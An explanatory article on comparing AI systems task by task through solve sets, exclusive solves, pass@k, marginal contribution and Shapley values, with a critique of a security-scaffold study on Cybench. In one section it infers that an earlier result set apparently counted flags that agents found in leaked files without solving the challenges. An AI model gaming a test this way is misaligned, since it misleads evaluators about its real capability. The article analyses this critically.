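# Exclusive solves and complementarity: comparing AI systems task by task

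## What are solve sets and exclusive solves?

Researchers usually compare AI systems by the share of tasks each one solves on a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Exclusive-solve analysis uses the same results, task by task, to identify which tasks each system solved, how much those lists overlap, and which tasks only one system solved.

Two systems that each score 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks may have solved the same 60 tasks, in which case someone who already has one system gains nothing on these tasks by adding the other. Or they may share only 20 successes, the minimum possible because 60 plus 60 exceeds 100 by 20, in which case together they solved all 100 tasks. The same scores are also possible with any overlap in between.

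Real pairs can be close to the first case. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the published results for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from GitHub. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks. They had 378 of these in common, so each solved 18 that the other did not, and together they solved 414. With the same scores, they could have had as few as 292 in common.

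A *system* is whatever the benchmark scores as one entry. Today that usually means a language model together with a *scaffold*, the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs its loop. Two entries built on the same model are therefore different systems if their scaffolds differ. Some writers call the scaffold a harness, and in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Scores can differ widely between scaffolds. Liu and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet in entries with nine different scaffolds, which solved between 168 and 317 of 500 tasks, though they note that some of that spread may come from how much work each team put in.

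A *run* is one independent attempt by one system at one task.

### A worked example

A *solve matrix* is a table of runs with tasks as rows, systems as columns and each success marked. Here is an invented one with three systems, eight tasks and one run per cell.

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| 5 | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| 6 | – | ✓ | – |
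| 7 | – | – | ✓ |
| 8 | – | – | – |
| **Total** | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Everything else can be derived from the columns with ordinary set operations. The notation below is close to that in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026), which used it to compare scaffolds wrapped around a single model.

| Quantity | In words | Notation | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
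| Solve set | the tasks a system solved in the runs observed | $S_A$ | A: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5; B: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6; C: 1, 2, 5, 7 |
| Union, or coverage | the tasks that at least one system solved | $S_A \cup S_B \cup S_C$ | tasks 1 to 7 |
| Core | the tasks that every system solved | $S_A \cap S_B \cap S_C$ | tasks 1 and 2 |
| Exclusive solves of A | the tasks that A solved and no other system did | $S_A \setminus (S_B \cup S_C)$ | none for A; task 6 for B; task 7 for C |

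A and B tie for the highest total score, and C has the lowest. B and C have one exclusive solve each, and A has none. Removing A from the group leaves the union at seven tasks, because B and C together solved every task A did, but removing C reduces it to six.

*Progress in Automated Theorem Proving, 1997–2001* (Sutcliffe, Fuchs and Suttner, 2001) says that one system *subsumes* another when it solves everything the other solves and something more. Neither B nor C subsumes A, because B missed task 5 and C missed tasks 3 and 4, so neither makes A redundant on its own. Together, they solved everything A solved. How much credit A should get is a separate problem, for which people use measures such as marginal contribution and the Shapley value.

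The number of exclusive solves also differs from the gain in coverage. The two SWE-bench leaders had 36 exclusive solves between them, but adding one system's solves to the other's gains only 18 tasks.

### Exclusive compared with whom?

If only A and B were compared, A would have one exclusive solve (task 5) and so would B (task 6). Adding C, which also solved task 5, removes A's exclusive solve even though A's results don't change. It also shrinks the core from four tasks to two and expands the union from six to seven.

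In general, adding a system to a group can take exclusive solves away from the existing systems, shrink the core, and enlarge the union, but it can never do the reverse of any of these. In Liu and colleagues' counts, as the group widened from the top two entries to the top ten and then the top fifty, the tasks that every entry had solved fell from 378 to 285 to 146, and the tasks that none had solved fell from 86 to 51 to 35. "System A has five exclusive solves" is therefore incomplete without knowing which other systems were compared. Entering two near-copies of a good system will eliminate most of the exclusive solves of both.

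Competition organisers had met this problem by 2009. The SAT Competition (2009) was a contest for programs that work out whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true. Its organisers wrote that a solver which succeeds where the others fail deserves recognition as an innovation. Their earlier scoring scheme had counted such successes towards the ranking, so the order of two solvers could depend on the results of a third. The organisers wanted a score without that dependence.

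Exclusive solves by AI models also go out of date. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with 48 in its top level, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported one problem that only GPT-5 Pro had solved. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported a solution to another Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so an older model could still be the only one to have solved a problem on about one of the 48.

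### Each cell is one draw

A solve matrix records the result of one attempt by each system at each task, which doesn't settle what the system can do. Language models produce different outputs from one run to the next. As Anthropic explains, an agent may have a 90% chance of passing one task and a 50% chance of passing another, so it may fail a task tomorrow that it passed today. That chance is the system's *success probability* on the task, and each tick or dash in the matrix is a single draw from it.

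Epoch AI's results for GPT-5 Pro are a small example. Epoch AI tested the model on Tier 4 once through the web app and once through its own scaffold. Each run solved six problems. Four of these were the same in both runs, and each run solved two that the other missed, for a total of eight. Strictly speaking, these are two systems because the scaffold changed, but Epoch AI counted them as two attempts by one model. The results don't show which description is more useful, because either the scaffolds or luck could account for the four unshared problems.

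*Pass@k* is the usual measure of success over repeated attempts. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs of the same system solves a task, averaged over the tasks. If the runs are independent and each solves a given task with probability $p$, the probability for that task is $1-(1-p)^k$, because $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that all $k$ runs fail. When $p = 0.5$, two runs give 75% and ten runs give 99.9%.

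The averaging across tasks has to come last. One system might always solve half of its tasks and never solve the rest, while another has even odds on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, and a single run of each would look much the same. After ten runs, the first is still at 50%, but the second is at 99.9%.

### Observed and underlying complementarity

Two systems show *observed complementarity* when their solve sets differ in the recorded runs, as almost any two systems' will. They have *underlying complementarity*, a stronger property, when their success probabilities differ from task to task in such a way that a mix of the two does better than the same number of runs, or the same spending, on the better one alone. Anyone deciding whether to pay for both systems needs to know about underlying complementarity, but a matrix with one run per cell shows only observed complementarity.

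Three invented pairs illustrate the difference. Each pair attempts 100 tasks, all runs are independent and cost the same, and the figures are averages over many repetitions.

| Success probabilities | Only P solves | Only Q solves | Union: one run each of P and Q | Union: two runs of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q both 50% on every task | 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| P 80% on every task, Q 40% | 48 | 8 | 88 | 96 |
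| P 90% on half the tasks and 10% on the rest, Q the reverse | 41 | 41 | 91 | 59 |

In every pair, both systems have exclusive solves. The evenly matched pair has 50, yet running P twice would do just as well as running both systems. When P is simply stronger, Q still solves about eight tasks that P missed, but a second run of P would have been a better use of the money. Only the specialists have underlying complementarity. They have 82 exclusive solves, more than the evenly matched pair, so the count carries some information, but interpreting it requires comparing it with the count expected by chance.

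Published work often infers complementarity directly from the number of exclusive solves. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) compares a coding scaffold called iCAT-Agent with several others. On SWE-bench Verified, with the model MiniMax M2.5 in both scaffolds, iCAT-Agent solved 37 tasks that mini-SWE-agent missed, and mini-SWE-agent solved 19 that iCAT-Agent missed. The paper concludes that iCAT-Agent can "effectively complement existing agent scaffolds". That may be true, but a second run of either scaffold would probably also have solved some tasks that its first run missed. The paper's qualitative evidence is better. Many of iCAT-Agent's exclusive solves were complicated bugs that needed several rounds of running the code and revising the repair, which is what the scaffold is built to do.

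In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen systems on 85 hard tasks in scientific software. The best system solved 57 tasks, while 72 were solved by at least one system and eleven by exactly one. They are more guarded about the union of 72 tasks, which they call "observed complementarity" and do not present as the score of a combination they had tested.

### Where the idea came from, and its uses

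This kind of analysis is older than language models. In 2001 Geoff Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner, who evaluated programs that prove theorems automatically, imagined a "state-of-the-art system" that could solve any problem that at least one existing prover could solve. Sutcliffe and colleagues used the idea in the same year to measure their field's progress. They gave the imagined system the time of the fastest real prover on each problem, and noted that someone could build it by running all the provers in parallel.

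Other researchers later wrote of an "ideal portfolio" or an "oracle". The name that stuck, *virtual best solver*, seems to come from the 2009 SAT Competition; *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, by Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, traces it there "to our knowledge". It means an imaginary selector that picks the best system for each task with hindsight. If only solving the task counts, its solve set is the union of the individual systems' solve sets. In the applications category of the SAT Competition's *minisat hack track* (2009), the best real solver solved 149 of 292 problems and the virtual best solver 169. CRIL, the French computing laboratory that hosts these results, still used the same definition in 2024, for a contest in which the figures were 160 and 175 out of 208. The virtual best solver's score tends to be too high when the solvers are randomized, because, as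 Cameron and colleagues showed, even many copies of one such solver will appear to beat that solver.

Solve sets and exclusive solves can help buyers choose a system. Someone whose work resembles tasks 5 and 7 in the invented matrix has a reason to consider C despite its low total, though a weak one, because each cell reflects only one run.

People also use the same data to choose which systems to combine. Dang (2022), in *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results*, reanalysed the MiniZinc Challenge, a contest for programs that search for solutions under a set of constraints, and looked for the smallest groups that match the virtual best solver. Scores took account of speed and solution quality as well as success. On one track of the 2021 contest, the best single program, OR-Tools, reached 49.8% of the virtual best solver's score. Its best partner was Yuck, which was second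 to last in the official ranking, and together they reached 62.0%.

The union can also serve as an estimate of what all available systems could do together. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) pooled every run Epoch AI had on the benchmark's easier tiers. The best single run solved 29% of the 290 problems, while all the runs together solved 165, or 57%. Epoch AI reasoned that if today's models can solve a problem even occasionally, tomorrow's will probably solve it reliably. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on those tiers, according to Epoch AI. That fits the reasoning, but the score alone does not establish it without checking whether the problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved were mostly among the 165.

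## What does the analysis look like on real results?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose notation the worked example uses, tested whether different scaffolds around the same model solve different tasks. They ran a model called alias2-mini in four scaffolds, and later a fifth, giving each scaffold one run at each of 33 security challenges. They published the complete solve matrix in May 2026, so anyone can check their conclusions against it.

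The challenges come from Cybench, a benchmark of about 40 exercises taken from hacking competitions. A system works in a sealed environment and succeeds by submitting a hidden string called a flag (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026, *Beyond Success Rate*). Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues kept the 33 exercises that passed their automated set-up checks.

The study's arithmetic is worth checking because seven of its eight authors work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes the model and two of the scaffolds. Alias Robotics' *CSI Cybersecurity Superintelligence* advertises a subscription to the model and the combined scaffolds, with this study as supporting evidence.

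The four main scaffolds are:

- **Claude**, which is Anthropic's Claude Code program. In this study it runs alias2-mini, not one of Anthropic's models.
- **Codex**, which is OpenAI's Codex CLI. Like Claude Code, it lets the model issue commands freely in a loop.
- **CAI**, Alias Robotics' older scaffold, which offers fewer tools and limits turns and spending.
- **GCAI**, the company's 1,344-line minimal scaffold. A language model wrote successive versions of it, and the developers kept the ones that scored better on Cybench items, so it had an advantage the outside scaffolds lacked.

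The comparison used a model of middling ability because a stronger one would have solved most of the easier challenges in any scaffold. In *CT0* (2026), stronger models had up to three attempts at each of the same 33 challenges. The company's newer alias3 solved 28 and GPT-5.5 solved 27.

### Counting the patterns

With four scaffolds, there are 16 possible combinations of success and failure on a challenge. Eight of them occurred.

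| Claude | Codex | GCAI | CAI | Challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 6 |
| ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
| ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | 2 |
| ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 2 |
| ✓ | – | – | – | 1 |
| – | ✓ | – | – | 1 |
| – | – | – | ✓ | 1 |
| – | – | – | – | 16 |
| **15** | **15** | **10** | **7** | **33** |

The bottom row gives each scaffold's total, found by adding up the rows where it has a tick. The union is 17 challenges and the core is four. Claude, Codex and CAI have one exclusive solve each, and GCAI has none. Claude and Codex each solved everything that GCAI solved.

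Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the three exclusive solves "the direct evidence of complementarity". The table contains more evidence of overlap than of complementarity. Of the 17 challenges that at least one scaffold solved, 12 were solved by at least three of the four scaffolds.

The authors draw these counts as an *UpSet chart*, a design that *Accessible Text Descriptions for UpSet Plots* (2025) credits to Lex and colleagues. Each column represents one combination of scaffolds. Filled dots mark the scaffolds in the combination, and the bar above shows how many challenges were solved by those scaffolds and no others. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends such charts over Venn diagrams for comparing more than three models, because overlapping circles become unworkable. The authors left out the optional bar for items that belong to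 no set, so the chart doesn't show the largest group in the study, the 16 unsolved challenges.

Each bar counts the challenges solved by exactly the systems it names. The bar for Claude and Codex has a height of two because they both solved two challenges that no other system solved. Including challenges that other systems also solved, they had 14 solves in common, which is the sum of the first four rows of the table.

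### How similar are the solve sets?

*Jaccard similarity* turns the overlap between two sets into a number from 0 to 1. It is the number of challenges that both systems solved divided by the number that at least one of them solved:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}$$

The solve matrix gives these values:

| Pair | Both solved | At least one solved | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
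| Claude and Codex | 14 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Claude and GCAI | 10 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Codex and GCAI | 10 | 15 | 0.67 |
| Claude and CAI | 6 | 16 | 0.38 |
| Codex and CAI | 6 | 16 | 0.38 |
| GCAI and CAI | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

Low similarity doesn't make two systems a good pair. GCAI and CAI are the least similar, but together they solved only 13 challenges, fewer than Claude or Codex solved alone. Claude is also less similar to GCAI than to Codex, yet GCAI adds nothing to Claude's solves and Codex adds one. GCAI's similarity to Claude is lower only because GCAI solved fewer challenges.

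The paper measures the gain from combining scaffolds by finding the most challenges that any group of each size solved between them. The best single scaffold solved 15 challenges, the best pair 16, the best three 17, and all four also 17. The paper names Codex and Claude as the best pair, but the matrix shows that CAI with either of them also reaches 16. The best group of three is Claude, Codex and CAI. These groups were chosen after seeing the results, so new runs might favour others. Working out whether the extra solves were worth their cost takes a separate calculation.

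The fifth scaffold was Mistral Vibe, a small coding agent from the French company Mistral AI. It solved ten challenges. Nine were already in the union, and the tenth, `crushing`, raised the union to 18. The authors conclude that complementarity persists across different families of scaffold, but one extra solve from 33 more runs is weak evidence for that. Their breakdown of the runs by difficulty also adds up to 12 solves, not ten.

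### The second set of results

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe seven exclusive solves in their discussion section (four for CAI, two for GCAI, one for Claude and none for Codex), but the solve matrix contains only three. The appendix tables on similarity, scaffold combinations and cost per run belong to the same set of results as the discussion section.

| | Main matrix: solved | Main matrix: exclusive | Other set: solved | Other set: exclusive |
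|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Codex | 15 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| GCAI | 10 | 0 | 17 | 2 |
| CAI | 7 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Union | 17 | | 29 | |
| Core | 4 | | 7 | |

The other set of figures is internally consistent, so a few misprints can't explain the mismatch. The paper lists the union for every possible group of scaffolds. Leaving out CAI lowers the union from 29 to 25, so CAI has four exclusive solves. Claude's 18 solves and Codex's 20 have a union of 22, which means they overlap on 16. Dividing 16 by 22 gives the 0.73 printed in the similarity table, but the text above that table gives 0.88, the value from the main matrix. The listed unions also imply a core of seven challenges, and the paper names seven in another passage.

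The two sets also differ on individual challenges. In the main matrix, `back_to_the_past` is CAI's exclusive solve, but all four scaffolds solved it in the other set. `crushing` is GCAI's exclusive solve in the other set, but none of the four solved it in the main matrix, which is why it could become Mistral Vibe's exclusive solve.

The paper's practical advice depends on the other set. The authors recommend adding the scaffold that is "most structurally distant from the ones already included", even if it scores poorly alone. Their example is GCAI, which they call the weakest scaffold but one the best group of three "cannot drop". That is correct for the other set, where Claude, GCAI and CAI together solved all 29 challenges in the union. In the main matrix, however, GCAI is the only one of the four scaffolds that can be dropped without losing any solved challenges.

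Starting with Codex and adding one scaffold shows the difference:

| Added to Codex | Gain in the main matrix | Gain in the other set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 2 |
| GCAI | 0 | 4 |
| CAI | 1 | 6 |

In the other set, the two scaffolds built least like Codex add the most. In the main matrix, Claude works much like Codex but adds as much as CAI, so the main matrix doesn't support the advice.

The company's marketing repeats both versions. Alias Robotics' *CSI multi-scaffold orchestration*, the product's launch announcement, credits Codex with a challenge that no other scaffold solved, then a few paragraphs later puts Codex's unique value at "exactly zero". Alias Robotics' *Scaffolds*, a product page, still advertises GCAI as solving "what iterative tool-loops miss". Those tool loops are Claude and Codex, and in the main matrix they solved everything that GCAI solved.

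### Why are there two sets?

The authors don't explain this. The best clue is that they label the main matrix's results "under post-fix anti-cheat". To prevent cheating, they made a file containing the flags unreadable and deleted other copies of the flags from the target machines. A natural inference is that the other set came first, that some of its solves were flags the systems had found without solving the task, and that the fix removed those solves.

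All four scaffolds have lower totals in the main matrix, whereas luck alone would probably have raised some and lowered others. CAI's total fell the most, from 19 to 7.

CAI's costs in the other set also fit. Eleven of its runs stopped close to its $10 spending limit, three have no recorded cost, and the remaining 19, the same as its number of solves, cost less. Seven of those 19 were on challenges with time limits of 90 minutes or more, yet each ended within a minute and a half and cost at most 35 cents. CAI solved none of those seven challenges in the main matrix. If the quick runs were successes, leaked flags would be an obvious explanation, but the cost table doesn't mark which runs succeeded, and a run can also end quickly because the system gives up.

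So the inference is plausible but unconfirmed. The paper's appendix does mention an "older, contaminated dataset", but only when discussing logs of how much text the model processed, and it doesn't connect the phrase to the solves. The two campaigns may also have differed in other ways. The main matrix is the better one to rely on, because it matches the paper's headline scores and has the anti-cheating label.

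### What happened to the unsolved challenges

Sixteen challenges were not solved by any of the four scaffolds. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call these the "hard ceiling" of alias2-mini under the conditions they tested. Later campaigns with the same model solved six of them.

In the first of these campaigns, all four scaffolds started each challenge at the same time on separate copies, without communicating, and the first correct flag ended the attempt. They again solved 17 challenges, gaining `ezmaze`, one of the 16, and losing `noisier_crc`, which had been Codex's exclusive solve. The paper attributes both changes to chance. Because the first success stopped the other three scaffolds, this campaign shows which scaffold was fastest but can't show which solves were exclusive.

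Mistral Vibe's `crushing` was another of the 16. The remaining four came from the "blackboard" version, in which the scaffolds could share notes in a common file. This version solved 19 challenges, two more than the union of the separate runs, and the paper presents this result as the benefit of combining different scaffolds.

The reported changes don't add up to 19 solves. Five gains and one loss from the parallel campaign's 17 would make 21. One of the five, `were_pickle_phreaks_revenge`, can't be a gain if the paper's account of the parallel campaign is right, because that campaign differed from the original union only in `ezmaze` and `noisier_crc`. Removing it leaves 20. A second loss would bring the total to 19, but the paper doesn't identify one.

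The shared notes also can't explain all of the improvement. CAI stopped receiving the instructions to cooperate because it ignored them. It neither read nor wrote any notes, so the blackboard campaign was simply another attempt for it. Yet it solved `randsubware` and `noisy_crc`, two of the four new challenges, after failing both in its original run and in the parallel campaign. Notes may have helped Codex and Claude solve the other two, though another attempt could have been enough there as well.

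None of the three original exclusive solves proved to be a lasting difference between scaffolds. The task that only Codex had solved went unsolved in the parallel campaign, and the task that only CAI had solved went unsolved in the blackboard version. CAI solved the task that only Claude had solved in the blackboard version, again without reading any notes.

Each scaffold ran only once per challenge, and the paper acknowledges that rerunning a scaffold with a different random seed might recover some of the exclusive solves credited to others. The company's earlier tests also suggest this, since alias2-mini solved 16 of the 33 challenges with up to three attempts at each, only one fewer than the four scaffolds solved between them. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), earlier studies that compared scaffolds using a fixed model also ran each combination only once or twice.

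Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude from this caveat that 19 is a lower bound on what several scaffolds can solve together. That doesn't follow, because they report only one blackboard campaign, and random variation between runs could have made its result unusually high as easily as low.

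## How should credit be divided among systems that overlap?

In the invented matrix of three systems and eight tasks, A ties for first by total score but ranks last by exclusive solves. Researchers who study *algorithm portfolios*, groups of programs that someone runs side by side or chooses between, have three ways to measure a member's value.

The *standalone score* is the number of tasks a system solved. The *marginal contribution* is the number of tasks the group's combined set of solved tasks would lose without that system. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is the average number of tasks a system adds to that set over every order in which the systems could join the group.

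### Marginal contribution

When each task is either solved or unsolved, a system's marginal contribution equals its number of exclusive solves, because removing the system takes a task out of the union of solved tasks only if no other system solved it.

In *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2012) argued that competitions should recognise marginal contribution. They measured it on SATzilla, a program that examines each logic problem and predicts which solver to run. Using results from the 2011 SAT Competition, they rebuilt SATzilla without each solver in turn. The solver Sol had ranked only 11th of 24 on handcrafted problems, but removing it lowered the share of solvable problems that SATzilla solved by 8.1 percentage points. Removing Glucose2, which had won the applications category, lowered the share in that category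 by 0.4 points, because the other solvers there were so similar.

A solver's share of SATzilla's solves can differ greatly from its marginal contribution. On randomly generated problems, EagleUP produced 51.3% of SATzilla's solves, but its marginal contribution was only 2.2% because similar solvers could handle nearly all the same problems. SATzilla also sometimes chose badly and did better with fewer options, so a few solvers had negative marginal contributions, which is impossible with a plain union of solves.

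Xu and colleagues recall that the SAT Competition's old scoring scheme rewarded rare successes. Under that scheme, a solver called TTS took silver in 2007 with 39 solves, 12 of them exclusive, while Minisat took bronze with 72.

### The clone problem

If someone enters a strong system twice, neither copy has any exclusive solves, because both solve the same tasks. Removing either copy leaves the union of solved tasks unchanged, so each copy's marginal contribution is zero even though the system is as useful as before.

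Near-copies cause almost the same problem. Xu and colleagues found that two versions of a solver called March had marginal contributions of 0.0% and 0.2%, but removing both lowered SATzilla's performance by 4.0%. AI benchmarks are prone to this because many entries share a model or a scaffold.

One remedy is to measure what similar systems contribute together. In the security study, dropping Claude or Codex alone loses one challenge, but dropping both loses four. Someone still has to decide which systems to group.

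Marginal contributions also leave much of the group's success unassigned. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Measure Contributions in Algorithm Portfolios*, Rahwan and Michalak (2013) give an invented example in which four algorithms together score 200, but their marginal contributions of 30, 30, 20 and 20 total only 100. The calculation treats every algorithm as the last to join, even though only one can be. Rahwan and Michalak proposed using the Shapley value instead.

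### The Shapley value

Suppose the systems in the invented matrix join a group one at a time, and each gets credit for the tasks it adds to the union. There are six possible orders:

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **2.17** | **2.67** | **2.17** |

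A has no exclusive solve but ties with C, which has one. Every row adds up to seven, so the averages do too.

In general, let $v(G)$ be the number of tasks that a group $G$ solved between them. For $n$ systems, the Shapley value of system $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ joining orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of systems that joined before $i$. A system's standalone score is what it adds when it joins first, and its marginal contribution is what it adds when it joins last. The Shapley value includes both, along with everything in between.

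Going through every order soon becomes impractical, but for coverage there is a short cut. Take one task that $m$ systems solved. In any joining order, the first of those $m$ systems to arrive adds the task to the union and gets the whole point. Every order has equal weight, so each of the $m$ systems arrives first in $1/m$ of the orders and earns $1/m$ of a point on average. The union is a count of tasks, so these shares can simply be added up:

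$$\phi_i = \sum_{t \in S_i} \frac{1}{m_t}$$

Here $S_i$ is the system's solve set and $m_t$ is the number of systems that solved task $t$. System A solved two tasks that both other systems also solved and three that only one other system solved, which gives $2 \times \frac{1}{3} + 3 \times \frac{1}{2} = 2.17$, as in the table.

The argument that this is a fair division rests on four conditions, which Rahwan and Michalak set out:

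- The shares add up to the group's total.
- A system that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Two systems that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- If the score is the sum of two other scores, each system's share is the sum of its shares under those two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions. The conditions concern how to divide a total, but they don't establish that a buyer should care about each system's share.

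### Credit in the security study

In the main matrix from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Claude shared four of its 15 solves with all three other scaffolds, eight with two others and two with one other, and had one to itself. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\frac{4}{4} + \frac{8}{3} + \frac{2}{2} + 1 = 5.67$$

The same calculation for the other scaffolds gives:

| Scaffold | Standalone score | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
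|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15 | 1 | 5.67 |
| Codex | 15 | 1 | 5.67 |
| GCAI | 10 | 0 | 3.00 |
| CAI | 7 | 1 | 2.67 |
| **Sum** | **47** | **3** | **17** |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 17 challenges in the union. The standalone scores count most challenges several times, and the marginal contributions leave out 14 of the 17.

GCAI outranks CAI despite having no exclusive solve. The reason becomes clear when the average is split up by the position in which each scaffold joins:

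| Position | GCAI adds, on average | CAI adds, on average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 |
| Second | 2 | 1.67 |
| Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3.00** | **2.67** |

GCAI's credit comes only from orders in which it joins the group before both Claude and Codex, because it adds nothing once either is present. CAI always adds at least one challenge, whichever systems are already in the group. On these results, someone who already has Claude or Codex should therefore prefer CAI to GCAI, even though CAI has a lower Shapley value.

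### Results from solver competitions

Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, applied all three measures to SAT competitions. Their scoring adds a small bonus for speed, too small to outweigh one extra solve. These are some of their 2014 results, with marginal contributions rounded to whole exclusive solves:

| Track | Solver | Solved | Exclusive | Shapley value |
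|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | dimetheus | 115 | 16 | 32.5 |
| Random | BalancedZ | 101 | 2 | 18.1 |
| Crafted | SparrowToRiss | 206 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Crafted | glueSplit_clasp | 208 | 2 | 11.9 |
| Crafted | Riss | 172 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Crafted | Riss.1 | 172 | 0 | 6.9 |

On the random track, which had ten solvers and 225 problems, dimetheus came first on every measure. Its lead over BalancedZ was modest by total score but large by Shapley value. The ten Shapley values add up to about 135, the number of problems solved by at least one solver, so the other nine solvers together must have solved 119 problems, only four more than dimetheus's own total.

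The crafted track had 33 solvers and 300 problems, and only three solvers had any exclusive solves. SparrowToRiss was not one of them, but it had the highest Shapley value because it solved many problems that few others could. Its lead over glueSplit_clasp was about two-thirds of a point, less than the value of one exclusive solve, so slightly different results could have reversed the order.

Riss and Riss.1 are a real example of the clone problem. They had identical totals and no marginal contribution, but each had a Shapley value of 6.9. Fréchette and colleagues take this to suggest that a portfolio should include at least one of them, but that doesn't follow, because every solver that solves anything has a positive Shapley value. GCAI has a positive value too, although either Claude or Codex makes it redundant. A better test would be to remove Riss and Riss.1 together and count the problems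 the group can no longer solve.

A solver can also rank far higher by Shapley value than by total score. On the 2013 applications track, minipure solved 156 problems, the third-lowest total among the 28 solvers listed, but had the second-highest Shapley value.

Dang found similar cases in the MiniZinc Challenge, where Yuck, a low-ranked solver, was the best partner for OR-Tools in 2021. Yuck also belonged to the best group of every larger size that year, and its contribution was important in Dang's Shapley analysis. In 2020, however, Yuck was the last solver to enter the best group, raising the group's score from 99.8% to 100% of the virtual best solver's. OR-Tools' best partner that year was flatzingo, which placed fourth and raised the score from 59.7% to 71.7%. Yuck's value as a partner evidently depended on the year's problems and competitors.

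Dang's printed formula for the Shapley value leaves out the weights. It adds up a solver's contributions to every possible group without accounting for how often each group arises among the joining orders. This can change a ranking. In the security matrix, GCAI and CAI would tie under the unweighted sum.

### Credit for solving a task first

The ordinary Shapley value gives an old system less and less credit as newer ones solve the same tasks. Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, consider this unfair to systems that advanced the field when they appeared. Their *temporal Shapley value* averages only over orders in which older systems join before newer ones. For coverage, the point for each task therefore goes to the earliest system that solved it, or is shared if several such systems date from the same year.

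When Kotthoff and colleagues pooled solvers from the SAT competitions of 2007 to 2014, dimetheus ranked first on the random track by ordinary Shapley value but ninth by the temporal version. Strong early solvers could already handle many of the problems on which it beat its rivals. The temporal version is useful for tracing the history of the field, but someone choosing a solver today has no reason to prefer one because it came earlier.

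### Which measure to use

Someone who will run only one system should start with standalone scores. Someone who already has several systems needs to know how much a new one would add to them, which may differ from its marginal contribution to everything on the leaderboard. Shapley values are better suited to dividing a prize or describing how much of a field's combined results each entrant accounts for.

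Shapley values still depend on which systems entered. If someone adds a second copy of Claude, with identical results, to the security matrix, each copy gets 3.97 points. Claude's combined credit rises from 5.67 to 7.93, and the other scaffolds lose credit. GCAI and CAI both fall to 2.30, and a third copy of Claude would put CAI ahead of GCAI. The Shapley value keeps clones from losing all their credit, but it rewards a team for submitting the same system repeatedly.

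Adding a different system changes the shares as well. Mistral Vibe, the fifth scaffold in the security study, solved ten challenges, one of them exclusively. Its Shapley value would be between 3.05 and 4.17, depending on which other nine it solved. That is more than GCAI's, although GCAI also solved ten. The original four scaffolds would then share at most 14.95 points instead of 17.

Errors and luck in the matrix also affect the shares. If CAI had failed the one challenge that only it solved, its Shapley value would have dropped from 2.67 to 1.67. CAI ranks last by Shapley value in the main matrix, but first, with 9.25 points out of 29, when the values are calculated from the unions listed in the security study's other set of results, which may include leaked flags.

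Choosing the systems with the highest Shapley values does not always give the best group either. Fréchette and colleagues say that this is not an automatic method for building a portfolio. In the main security matrix, the three scaffolds with the highest Shapley values, Claude, Codex and GCAI, together solved 16 challenges. Replacing GCAI with CAI, which has the lowest value, raises the total to 17.

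## Which combinations of systems are worth their cost?

Shapley values and exclusive solves are scores for individual systems, and neither accounts for price. A buyer can instead compare groups of systems by what each group costs and how many tasks at least one member solved.

### Comparing every group

$K$ systems can form $2^K - 1$ groups, because each system is either in or out and the empty group doesn't count. Four systems, for example, can form 15 groups. A group's cost is the sum of its members' costs. One group *dominates* another if it solves at least as many tasks for no more money, and either solves more tasks or costs less. The groups that no other group dominates are *Pareto-optimal*, and together they form the *Pareto frontier*.

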